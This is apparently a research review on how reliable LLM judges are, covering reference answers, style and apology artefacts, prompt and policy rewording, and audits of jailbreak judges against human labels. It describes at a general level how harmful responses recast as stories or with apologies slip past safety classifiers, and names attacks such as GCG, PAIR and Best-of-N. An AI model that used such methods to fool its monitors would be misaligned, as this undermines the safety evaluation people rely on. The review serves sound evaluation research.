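2. Replace the answer with a false one. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, here the name Bing Russell. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland consists of.
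3. Write one sentence that gives the original answer and another that gives the false one.
4. Have the judge grade both sentences against the original reference, and then both against the false reference.

The judge's only task was to decide whether a sentence agreed with the reference. If the reference is Bing Russell, the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". Accuracy is the average over the two sentences.

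On SciQ, a set of school science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-4o wasn't guessing, although guessing would also give about 50%. The detailed results show that judges with poor accuracy failed in quite different ways.

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the false reference | Accepted the true answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 95.3% |
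| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 58.3% |

GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference. GPT-4o rejected most answers, whether they matched the reference or were true, as if it required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted the true answer more often, so its accuracy was worse than chance. The small Qwen 3 model accepted most answers that matched either the reference or its own knowledge. In a benchmark with bad references, errors like GPT-4o's would lower a model's score, and errors like Qwen 3's would raise it.

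Several further tests support the explanation that the judges relied on their own knowledge. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference. The drop was larger when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It was smaller for questions about fast-changing facts, where the judge's knowledge is probably weaker.

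Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely on the reference alone reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model appealed to outside knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

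Rejecting "Bing Russell" is factually correct. Krumdick and colleagues would count it as a success because they compared verdicts with the truth, while Lee and colleagues count it as an error because they compared verdicts with the reference. If a fact has changed since the judge was trained, the reference is the better guide. But if the reference is one of the 15 faulty ones in MT-Bench, following it gives a wrong score. Evaluators can't tell whether the judge should follow the references until someone has checked them.

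The two sets of results are also compatible. Judges resisted false answers most when the answers were absurd or contradicted well-known facts. The wrong finance references were more like plausible swaps, because they differed from the right ones only in their details and the judges often found the questions hard. GPT-4o handled plausible swaps better, with 77.1% accuracy on SciQ.

### Whether more capable judges avoid the problem

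Lee and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the fault persists as judges become more capable. The figures below are for random swaps on SciQ.

| Judge | Accuracy with original references | With false references | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 |
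| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |

Size alone didn't help. Among the ordinary Qwen 3 models, the larger one did worse, but among the thinking versions, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, the larger one did much better. Of the 13 judges in the full study, 11 lost at least 40 points. The exceptions were the larger thinking version of Qwen 3 and GPT-5, which never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

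At least one capable judge, GPT-5, had almost none of this fault, and the study doesn't establish why. Training in long reasoning may be part of the explanation, but prompting GPT-4o to reason made the fault worse on random swaps. GPT-5 might have had an advantage on the plausible swaps because it wrote them, but that wouldn't explain its results on the random ones. Evaluators who use a recent judge can run the swap test on it with only a set of questions, their known answers and some false answers to swap in.

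Even a judge that passes this test depends completely on the reference. GPT-5, as instructed, accepted 98.8% of the false answers that matched a false reference, so any mistakes in the references would lead directly to scoring errors.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference can be true and still mislead a judge that follows it, because other answers may also be right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined this with EVOUNA, which contains five systems' answers to trivia questions and a list of accepted answers for each question. Annotators judged 26 of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA to be factually correct. Judges given only the reference list scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average. Judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

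To find out how common such answers are, the researchers sampled 998 new answers and had two annotators check 400 of them against outside sources, without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

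FactForm, the paper's own grader, uses this asymmetry. It accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks the answer against a short note compiled from Wikipedia. An LLM writes the searches from the question alone, so the answer under review can't influence the evidence. The table compares FactForm with the best judge that was given only the references.

| | Average score given to wrong answers | Average shortfall from 1 on correct answers | Mean of the two errors |
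|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-only judge | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers but gave more credit to wrong ones. The reference-only judge was still better on answers that EVOUNA marked correct. FactForm's advantage also depended on its underlying model. When it used GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, its mean error was no lower than the other graders'. Looking up facts is therefore most useful when the references are incomplete or out of date.

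Missing answers can also reverse a comparison. Feng and colleagues looked at systems that state a probability of being right and withhold an answer when that probability is too low. Developers may use the stated probabilities as they are or rescale them, and they often choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). For rules a and b, grading errors shift the difference between the two Brier scores by

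−2 Σ wᵢ(pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ),

where pₐᵢ and p_bᵢ are the probabilities the rules give to answer i, sᵢ is the grader's score, Yᵢ is the human label and wᵢ is the answer's weight. The formula follows from expanding the squares, since the terms without a probability are the same for both rules and cancel.

Suppose rule a assigns a correct answer a probability of 0.72 and rule b assigns it 1.00. If the grader marks the answer wrong, the shift is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56 times the answer's weight, which favours the less confident rule a. If a grader's only errors are marking correct answers wrong, every error favours the rule that assigns the answer the lower probability.

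A pilot test produced such a reversal using exact matching, a crude method that accepts only the wording in the reference list. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and all 26 wrong ones. The rules selected with it appeared to beat the raw probabilities by 0.239 Brier points, but under human labels they were 0.103 points worse. With a cut-off of 0.8, these rules withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 answers and only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, their disadvantage under human labels shrank to 0.017 points, with an interval that included zero. The formula is exact, but it is still uncertain how often the choice of reference reverses a real decision.

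### One acceptable answer or many

A summary can take many more acceptable forms than the answer to a trivia question, so a reference may do more harm than good when judging one. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on FRANK, a set of machine-written news summaries in which people labelled the factual errors in each sentence. FRANK also includes a human-written reference summary for every article. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 632 sentences for errors, with different material shown beside the summary. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance, and a "positive" is a sentence that contains an error.

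| Material given to the judge | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither article nor reference | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing to check against. Adding the reference to the article more than doubled the false alarms, even though the judge could still check the facts in the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. For example, an article about a flood might report both the deaths and the cost of repairs. If the reference summary covers only the deaths, a judge that relies on it may flag an accurate sentence about the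 cost.

Questions with a single correct answer gave the opposite result. On 500 pairs of correct and false answers from HaluEval, another public dataset, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a reference nor background material, 0.852 with the background material, and 0.919 with the reference alone. Some of this gain arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy for the judge to pass. But the judge also caught slightly more false answers with the reference (88%) than with the background material (85%).

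The comparison between one and many acceptable answers used one judge and one set of summaries. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down their predictions about the summaries before running those tests, and repeated runs gave nearly the same figures. The HaluEval test was exploratory. A small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints about a summary referred to the labelled error, but under a stricter method based on quoted text, the judge still scored slightly lower with the reference alone than with no reference.

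### Judging without a reference

Removing the reference answer avoids its errors, but the judge then has only its own knowledge to rely on. As Feng and colleagues summarise it, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges without a reference tend to give too much credit to wrong answers. The finance study found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses, especially without a human reference.

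Judges without a reference can also be too harsh. Gemini flagged 80% of the correct sentences in FRANK when it had neither the article nor the reference. The method made false flags more likely, because Gemini was prompted to find defects and a sentence counted as flagged if any of three runs reported one.

In a separate HaluEval test, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and use it like a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative. Without a reference, the judge's errors go in different directions on different tasks, so evaluators can't remove them by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

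### Checking with a program

Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when a model revises its work on a judge's advice. They used IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that code can verify. The model's first answers satisfied 84% of the requirements. IFEval's code then scored its revisions after different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements satisfied |
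|---|---|
| Report from a judge that had not seen the instruction | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| The program's list of failed requirements | 90% |

A judge that saw the user's request without the specific requirements did nearly as much damage as one that lacked the whole instruction, which is an extreme case. The researchers kept judges out of the final scoring because, if the judge that gave the advice and the judge that scored the revision made similar errors, the harm would have looked like an improvement. The program both listed the failures and scored the revisions, so the 90% applies only to the requirements it can check and doesn't measure whether the responses were better in other ways.

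### Knowledge, similarity and correctness

These experiments separate three things that a judge's verdict may depend on: the judge's own knowledge, the response's similarity to the reference, and whether the response is correct. In an easy case, all three lead to the same verdict. The table shows what a judge that relied on only one of them would do in cases where they can differ.

| Case | Own knowledge | Similarity to the reference | Correctness |
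|---|---|---|---|
| Reference is wrong, response is right | accept | reject | accept |
| Reference is wrong, response repeats its error | reject | accept | reject |
| Reference leaves out a right answer, response gives it | accept | reject | accept |
| Judge's knowledge is wrong, reference and response are right | reject | accept | accept |

(In the first three rows, the judge's own knowledge is right.)

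The total score may not distinguish a judge that relies on similarity to the reference from one that relies on its own knowledge. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the reference answers to 10 of them are wrong. On those 10, the model gives the right answer five times and repeats the reference's error five times. A judge that relies on similarity gets all 10 verdicts wrong, but the five wrong rejections cancel the five wrong acceptances, and the score is still 70%. A judge that relies on its own knowledge also reports 70% if that knowledge is wrong on another 10 questions and the model shares five of those errors and answers the other five questions correctly. Shared errors are plausible when similar models write the responses, the references and the verdicts.

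Real judges mix these approaches, as GPT-4o did when it rejected both the true answer and the one that matched the false reference. Evaluators can find out what a judge relies on by changing the reference and seeing which verdicts change, but they still need labels to tell which verdicts were right.

### From factual answers to safe behaviour

None of these experiments compared a judge's verdicts with safety labels after changing a written description of safe behaviour, such as "decline to answer". How far the results apply to safety judgements depends on what such a description has in common with a factual answer.

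A wrong reference is probably a danger in safety evaluation too, because the danger comes from the judge following the reference text. In the earlier example about household cleaners, a judge that follows the reference "decline to answer" will give a low score to a response that warns people never to mix certain products, while a judge that relies on what it learned about safety in training may give the same response a high score. The mean rating would then depend on which judge the evaluators chose, even though the responses were identical.

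The benefit of a correct reference is less certain to carry over to safety metrics. The clearest gains came from questions with one right answer, which experts could verify. A safe response can take many forms, so the news summaries are a closer comparison, and there the reference did harm. That comparison is also inexact, because a reference summary is one example of a good output, while an expected behaviour may state a requirement that every good output has to meet. For example, "Does not explain how to produce the gas, and may warn against mixing the products" allows for many good responses, unlike a sample reply written out in full. A requirement seems likely to cause fewer false alarms than a sample reply, but this needs testing with safety labels.

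A judge's training gives it strong tendencies about what is harmful. The swapped-reference results suggest that these could override an expected behaviour that conflicts with them, much as GPT-4o's knowledge of science overrode the false references. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to question answering, and GPT-5's ability to follow a false answer about science doesn't show that it would follow an unusual safety policy.

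Evaluators could test their judge on a few hundred responses already labelled by raters. The judge would grade each response with the original description of the expected behaviour, with no description, with one from an unrelated prompt, and with one that demands the opposite behaviour. If the verdicts hardly change when the description demands the opposite, the judge is applying its own idea of safety and the descriptions add little. If most verdicts reverse, the score depends heavily on who wrote the descriptions. Evaluators can then compare the verdicts with the raters' labels to see whether the judge agrees with the raters more when it has the original descriptions than when it has none.

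With 200 responses, such a test can detect only fairly large effects. If adding the expected behaviour corrects 30 verdicts and makes 10 correct ones wrong, agreement with the labels rises by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The raters should work from the safety policy without seeing the expected behaviours. Otherwise their labels will partly repeat the text being tested, as happened when the finance graders had to treat the reference as correct.

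## Experiments that change the style, context or safety definition

Researchers can learn what a judge's verdict depends on by swapping the reference answer. They have also changed the style of the response, the background information beside it, the wording of the judge's instructions and the definition of harm. When a change shouldn't affect the verdict, as with a new layout for the response, they can count how often the verdict changes anyway. When a change should affect it, as with a different safety policy, they can count how often the verdict stays the same. Evaluators need both tests because a judge that never changed its verdict would pass the first.

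Both tests require someone to read the edited responses and check whether the edit changed the correct verdict. For example, if a model rewrites a harmful response as a story and leaves out the dangerous details, a judge that now returns "safe" is right.

### Changing the style of a response

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available judges trained to detect harm. The judges were ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers drew 100 responses, half of them harmful, from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). Three people had labelled each response, and the majority verdict was its label.

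Another LLM then rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the information. Humans relabelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the originals for 99% to 100% of them. Rewriting responses as stories had the largest effect.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: story | Safe responses flagged: original | Safe responses flagged: story |
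|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The paper's headline figure is a rise of up to 0.24 in the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by only 8 points because it also flagged fewer safe responses. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

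Each percentage is based on 50 responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses when they were written as stories, which is hard to explain by chance, but WildGuard missed only five more. All four judges date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current judge would perform.

An effect of this size could distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each give harmful responses to half of all requests, but the second tends to write stories. At the rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would label 55% of the first model's responses harmful and 39% of the second's. Text written deliberately to mislead a judge can cause much larger errors than a neutral change of style.

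### Apologies and other artefacts

An artefact, in this research, is a surface feature that often accompanies safe responses but doesn't make them safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested five of them on 11 judges that had to decide which of two responses was safer, or call a tie. The data consisted of 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse. The researchers:

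- put an apology in front of a response that still answered the request
- added a fake source
- added a closing offer of further help
- had a model rephrase the response at greater length
- swapped the order of the two responses.

In the first test, the judge compared a response with a copy that had the artefact added, so the right answer was a tie. The score is the copy's net win rate, from −100 to 100, where 0 is ideal. In the second test, the researchers added the artefact to all of one model's responses and measured the change in that model's win rate against another model, in points. For position, a positive score means the judge favoured the first response.

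| Judge | Apology, against an identical response | Apology, shift in win rate | Position, shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

An apology in front of an otherwise identical response won almost every comparison with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. This test exaggerates the practical effect, because even a slight preference for apologies decides the outcome when nothing else differs. The 15-point shift is a better guide to what an apologetic model would gain in a real comparison, and it is still larger than the gap between many models. Length hardly mattered in the second test, and several judges penalised the fake source. (Both researchers work for Cohere, which develops the Command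 models.)

Agreement with human labels didn't predict how robust judges were to the artefacts. Larger models generally agreed with people more often but weren't consistently more robust. A labelled set can't reveal this weakness if most of its safe responses begin with an apology, because a judge can match those labels just by detecting apologies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. The best jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because the last two favoured opposite positions. It was much more robust than a typical single judge, but the apology and position effects remained. Voting can cancel biases that point in different directions, but two of the three jurors in the table favoured apologies, enough for a majority, which may explain why the apology effect persisted. The researchers also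 picked the jurors using results from the same tests, so the jury's advantage is closer to a development-set score than a test score.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Versions that differed only in surface wording accounted for up to 20 points of that range.

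Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench and caused most of the variation. The harmful rate for copyright varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. People could reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song infringes copyright, so small differences in wording can have a larger effect. Zhang had no human labels and acknowledges that the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

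Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the safety policy that judges used to assess records of an AI agent's actions for violations. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the same prohibitions, exceptions and threshold. The researchers also gave each judge the identical prompt several times and subtracted the verdict changes that occurred without any rewording.

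For four small judges, the remaining changes averaged between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts across the equivalent rewordings. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without altering them, changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger and more recent model, changed its verdicts no more often under rewording than when the same prompt was repeated, so not all judges are sensitive to equivalent wording.

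### Adding context

A judge may also need information it didn't learn in training, such as the meaning of new slang. Alloula and colleagues tested this on 13 judges (ten general-purpose models and three trained specifically for safety). Their NovelPrompts set contains 194 requests that refer to words or events from after July 2024. In one, "learn Chinese" is an insult aimed at a sports player who is performing badly. People labelled the requests, and each judge graded them with no explanation of the word or event, with the right explanation, and with an explanation taken from another request.

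The right explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.09 for one OpenAI model to a slight loss for Qwen 3. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of local terms brought no consistent gain, probably because most of the judges already knew the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words. Adding context therefore seems useful mainly where it fills a gap in the judge's knowledge.

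### Changing the definition of unsafe

Alloula and colleagues then kept the requests fixed and changed the safety policy. The annotators had recorded each request's category and severity, so the researchers could determine the correct label under each new policy. One policy treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" would violate it.

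On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the new definitions, but only about 5% did. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15, but removing the definition made almost no difference to accuracy under the original policy. The judges had apparently been applying a boundary learned in training that happened to resemble that policy.

A control test makes it less likely that a general failure to follow instructions explains these results. When told to label any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe, most judges correctly classified over 95% of texts about sport and other subjects. However, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small Cohere model, misclassified 15% to 45% of requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport, and were therefore safe under this rule.

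The researchers also removed the word "unsafe" and asked the judges to sort requests into category 1 or category 2 by the same criteria. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, but some of the extra changes were wrong. For the first new definition, balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. For the stricter one, when the judges graded responses as well as requests, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about chance. Evaluators who remove the word need labels to find out whether doing so helped.

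Weng and colleagues' results look more favourable. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, their five judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly using the policy. Cosmetic changes altered far fewer verdicts, which undercuts the paper's claim that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". But a change in the expected direction isn't necessarily correct, and a lenient policy still treats the same kinds of behaviour as risky. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to call self-harm content safe or a request for help unsafe, which conflicts much more directly with safety training. The two studies also used different material, so this conflict may not explain why their results differ.

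### When an organisation has its own policy

An organisation that writes its own policy into the judge's prompt may still get scores based largely on the judge's built-in policy. Suppose a company that makes a tutor for young children forbids any discussion of sex or self-harm, including neutral information. Under its built-in policy, the judge would flag 20% of the tutor's responses, but the company's policy forbids those and another 15%. If the judge changes its verdict on only a third of the extra responses, as in the multilingual experiment, it flags 25% when it should flag 35%. Its sensitivity is then at most 71%, and these errors all make the tutor look safer than it is. For a newsroom that permits graphic descriptions of violence, the score could instead make the system look more dangerous than it is.

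A public benchmark is unlikely to reveal either problem if its labels follow a definition close to the judge's. The company needs raters to label its own responses under its own policy. In a random sample of 200 responses, only about 30 would get different labels under the two policies, so the company should oversample such responses and report the judge's accuracy on them separately.

Judges that adapted to one new safety definition tended to adapt to the other. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most adaptable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, but more adaptable judges weren't reliably more accurate.

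### A toolkit for running these tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that generates such tests from an existing benchmark. An LLM can edit each response to reverse the correct verdict, change only the spacing and indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter. The software can also repeat identical inputs, write essays for each level of a grading scale, and edit records of an agent's actions so that they break or satisfy a rubric. A person can accept, correct or reject each edit.

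The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 replacing Sonnet for the agent records. No judge did well on everything. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of national security and public safety risks, the judges gave the right verdict on an average of only 50% of the reversed responses. On HarmBench they did worse after changes in layout (50% to 62%) than after paraphrasing (72%), but on FORTRESS they did worse after paraphrasing.

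The judges made different errors on the agent records. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 inserted violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records edited to comply. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each missed two violations and wrongly flagged one compliant record.

These results are too imprecise to rank the judges. The 95% interval for 5 misses out of 16 runs from 14% to 56%, and the interval for 2 out of 16 runs from 3% to 36%. Most of the other tests used about ten original responses. Layout can't explain all the errors on the edited versions, because the judges scored only 68% on HarmBench when the researchers repeated responses without editing them. Reviewers also had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that the software was supposed to turn into violations.

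### From a cause of error to an error rate

When two versions of a response differ only in style and people give both the same label, a consistent change in the judge's verdicts shows that style can cause errors. It doesn't show how many errors style causes in a benchmark, which also depends on how common the style is. If a share f of the harmful responses are stories, the overall miss rate is

f × (miss rate on stories) + (1 − f) × (miss rate on other responses).

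The HarmBench classifier misses 36% of harmful responses written as stories and 12% of other harmful responses. At these rates, its overall miss rate is 13.2% if 5% of the harmful responses are stories and 24% if half are. The share of stories could be high in a test of jailbreaks that ask for fiction, and close to zero in a test of direct questions.

Evaluators can estimate f by reading a random sample of real responses and noting the style of the harmful ones. The miss rate on stories is harder to transfer, because a story written in reply to an attack may differ from a response that another model rewrote as a story. Real responses can also combine several causes of error, such as an apology, an unusual layout and a topic on which the policy departs from the judge's training. Experiments that change one feature at a time don't measure the combined effect. Human labels on real attack outputs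 do, but they don't by themselves identify the cause.

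## Audits of jailbreak judges against human labels

Several teams have compared judges' verdicts with human labels on responses to jailbreak attempts, and found agreement ranging from more than 90% to about chance level.

### From verdicts to an attack success rate

A jailbreak benchmark starts with a list of harmful requests. An attack rewrites each request or adds text to it, the target model responds, and a judge decides whether the response carries out the original request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate (ASR) of an attack g on a model f for a request y as

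ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are the prompts the attack produces for that request, f_T(xᵢ) is the first T tokens (word pieces) of the model's response, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Every choice in this formula affects the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing T alone could move the ASR by up to 30% under older judges that searched for refusal phrases, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. They also count a response as a success if the model clearly attempted the task, so a keylogger counts even if its code doesn't run. The ASR on HarmBench therefore measures a model's willingness rather than its skill, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the responses would be useful to a criminal.

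*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) identifies sources of error beyond the judge, including how researchers choose the requests, run the attacks and generate the responses.

### How HarmBench and StrongREJECT validated their judges

For most requests, HarmBench uses a version of Llama 2 13B trained to classify responses as its judge, while a separate program checks for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues first tested whether candidate judges could handle three awkward cases: a response that refuses and then complies, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text that answers a different request. Many judges from earlier studies failed. They then measured accuracy on hand-labelled responses.

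Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, describes that set as 596 request-response pairs drawn from many attacks and models, each labeled by three annotators. Gao retested HarmBench's classifier, alongside three small general-purpose models, against the majority labels. The published rates imply the following approximate counts.

| Judge | Harmful responses caught, of 270 | Harmless responses flagged, of 326 | ASR it would report |
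|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 90% of responses, though its developers built it to do well on this same set. The three general-purpose models are weak by current standards and Gao didn't tune their prompt, but the range from 3% to 53% on identical responses shows how much an attack success rate can depend on the judge.

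Gao recommends multiplying an attack success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, 53% × 0.835 gives 44%, very close to the human figure of 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini, 36% × 0.81 gives 29%, which is further from the human figure than the raw score. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successful attacks the judge missed, so it works only for a judge that misses very few.

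StrongREJECT deals with "empty" jailbreaks, where the model doesn't refuse but says nothing useful. Its rubric gives refusals a score of 0 and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. A separate fine-tuned model produces the score directly. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared these scores with human ratings but ran out of money partway through. By then raters had covered 17 jailbreaks each for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Dolphin, 9 for Llama 2 and 4 for GPT-4.

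The researchers checked whether StrongREJECT ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as people did. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was above 0.84 however they pooled the models. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned version always had the highest correlation, but HarmBench's classifier narrowly beat the rubric-based version in two of the four comparisons.

A high rank correlation doesn't require accurate success rates. If three jailbreaks succeed 5%, 10% and 30% of the time and a judge reports 40%, 50% and 70%, the rank correlation is still 1. The ranking is reliable only if the judge's errors are similar for every jailbreak, which a later audit tested.

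### An audit on responses to real attacks

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks. They suspected that judges validated on ordinary harmful and harmless text would struggle with such responses, which can be garbled, and with models whose style the judges hadn't seen.

1. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests.
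2. They attacked four models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. One method simply repeated the plain request. GCG added an optimised string of characters, and a variant, GCG-REINFORCE, used a judge's scores to improve that string. In PAIR, another LLM rewrote the request. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and kept the response that a judge rated most harmful.
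3. They ran the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge on the responses and kept only those it scored above 0.5.
4. People rated each remaining response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves. Workers on the Labelbox platform, who first had to pass a ten-item quiz, rated the other 4,272. A review of 90 Labelbox assignments found 95% agreement on harmful versus harmless.
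5. They compared the labels with four judges built for safety: HarmBench's classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

The main comparison used 2,746 responses, selected so that every combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Guessing would therefore be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, and on up to 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

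The judges performed poorly even when the threshold for "harmful" was changed. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. Human ratings of harm also didn't clearly rise as the attacks went through more rounds of optimisation.

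### What "near chance" applies to

The StrongREJECT filter in step 3 greatly limits what the headline result shows, because every harmless response in the labelled set is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged as harmful. A judge that always agreed with the filter would flag everything in the balanced set, getting the harmful half right and the harmless half wrong. It would score exactly 50%, even if it were 95% accurate on all the attack outputs. Judges that tend to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT should therefore score near 50% on this set.

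The researchers filtered the responses because most attack attempts end in a plain refusal, and paying people to label thousands of refusals would reveal little. But those easy cases count towards a judge's overall accuracy. If 800 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals, and a judge gets all of those and 54% of the other 200 right, its overall accuracy is 91%. The audit also has no data on harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show how many successful attacks a judge would overlook.

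The printed totals contain a discrepancy that affects how to read the audit. The paper lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The percentages are probably the wrong way round, because the paper also says that ratings became less common from 1 up to 5. Since StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the set, the harmful share is also its precision on that sample. A precision of 22% means that nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms. (The sample pools attacks in unequal numbers, so 22% isn't the precision for any one of them.)

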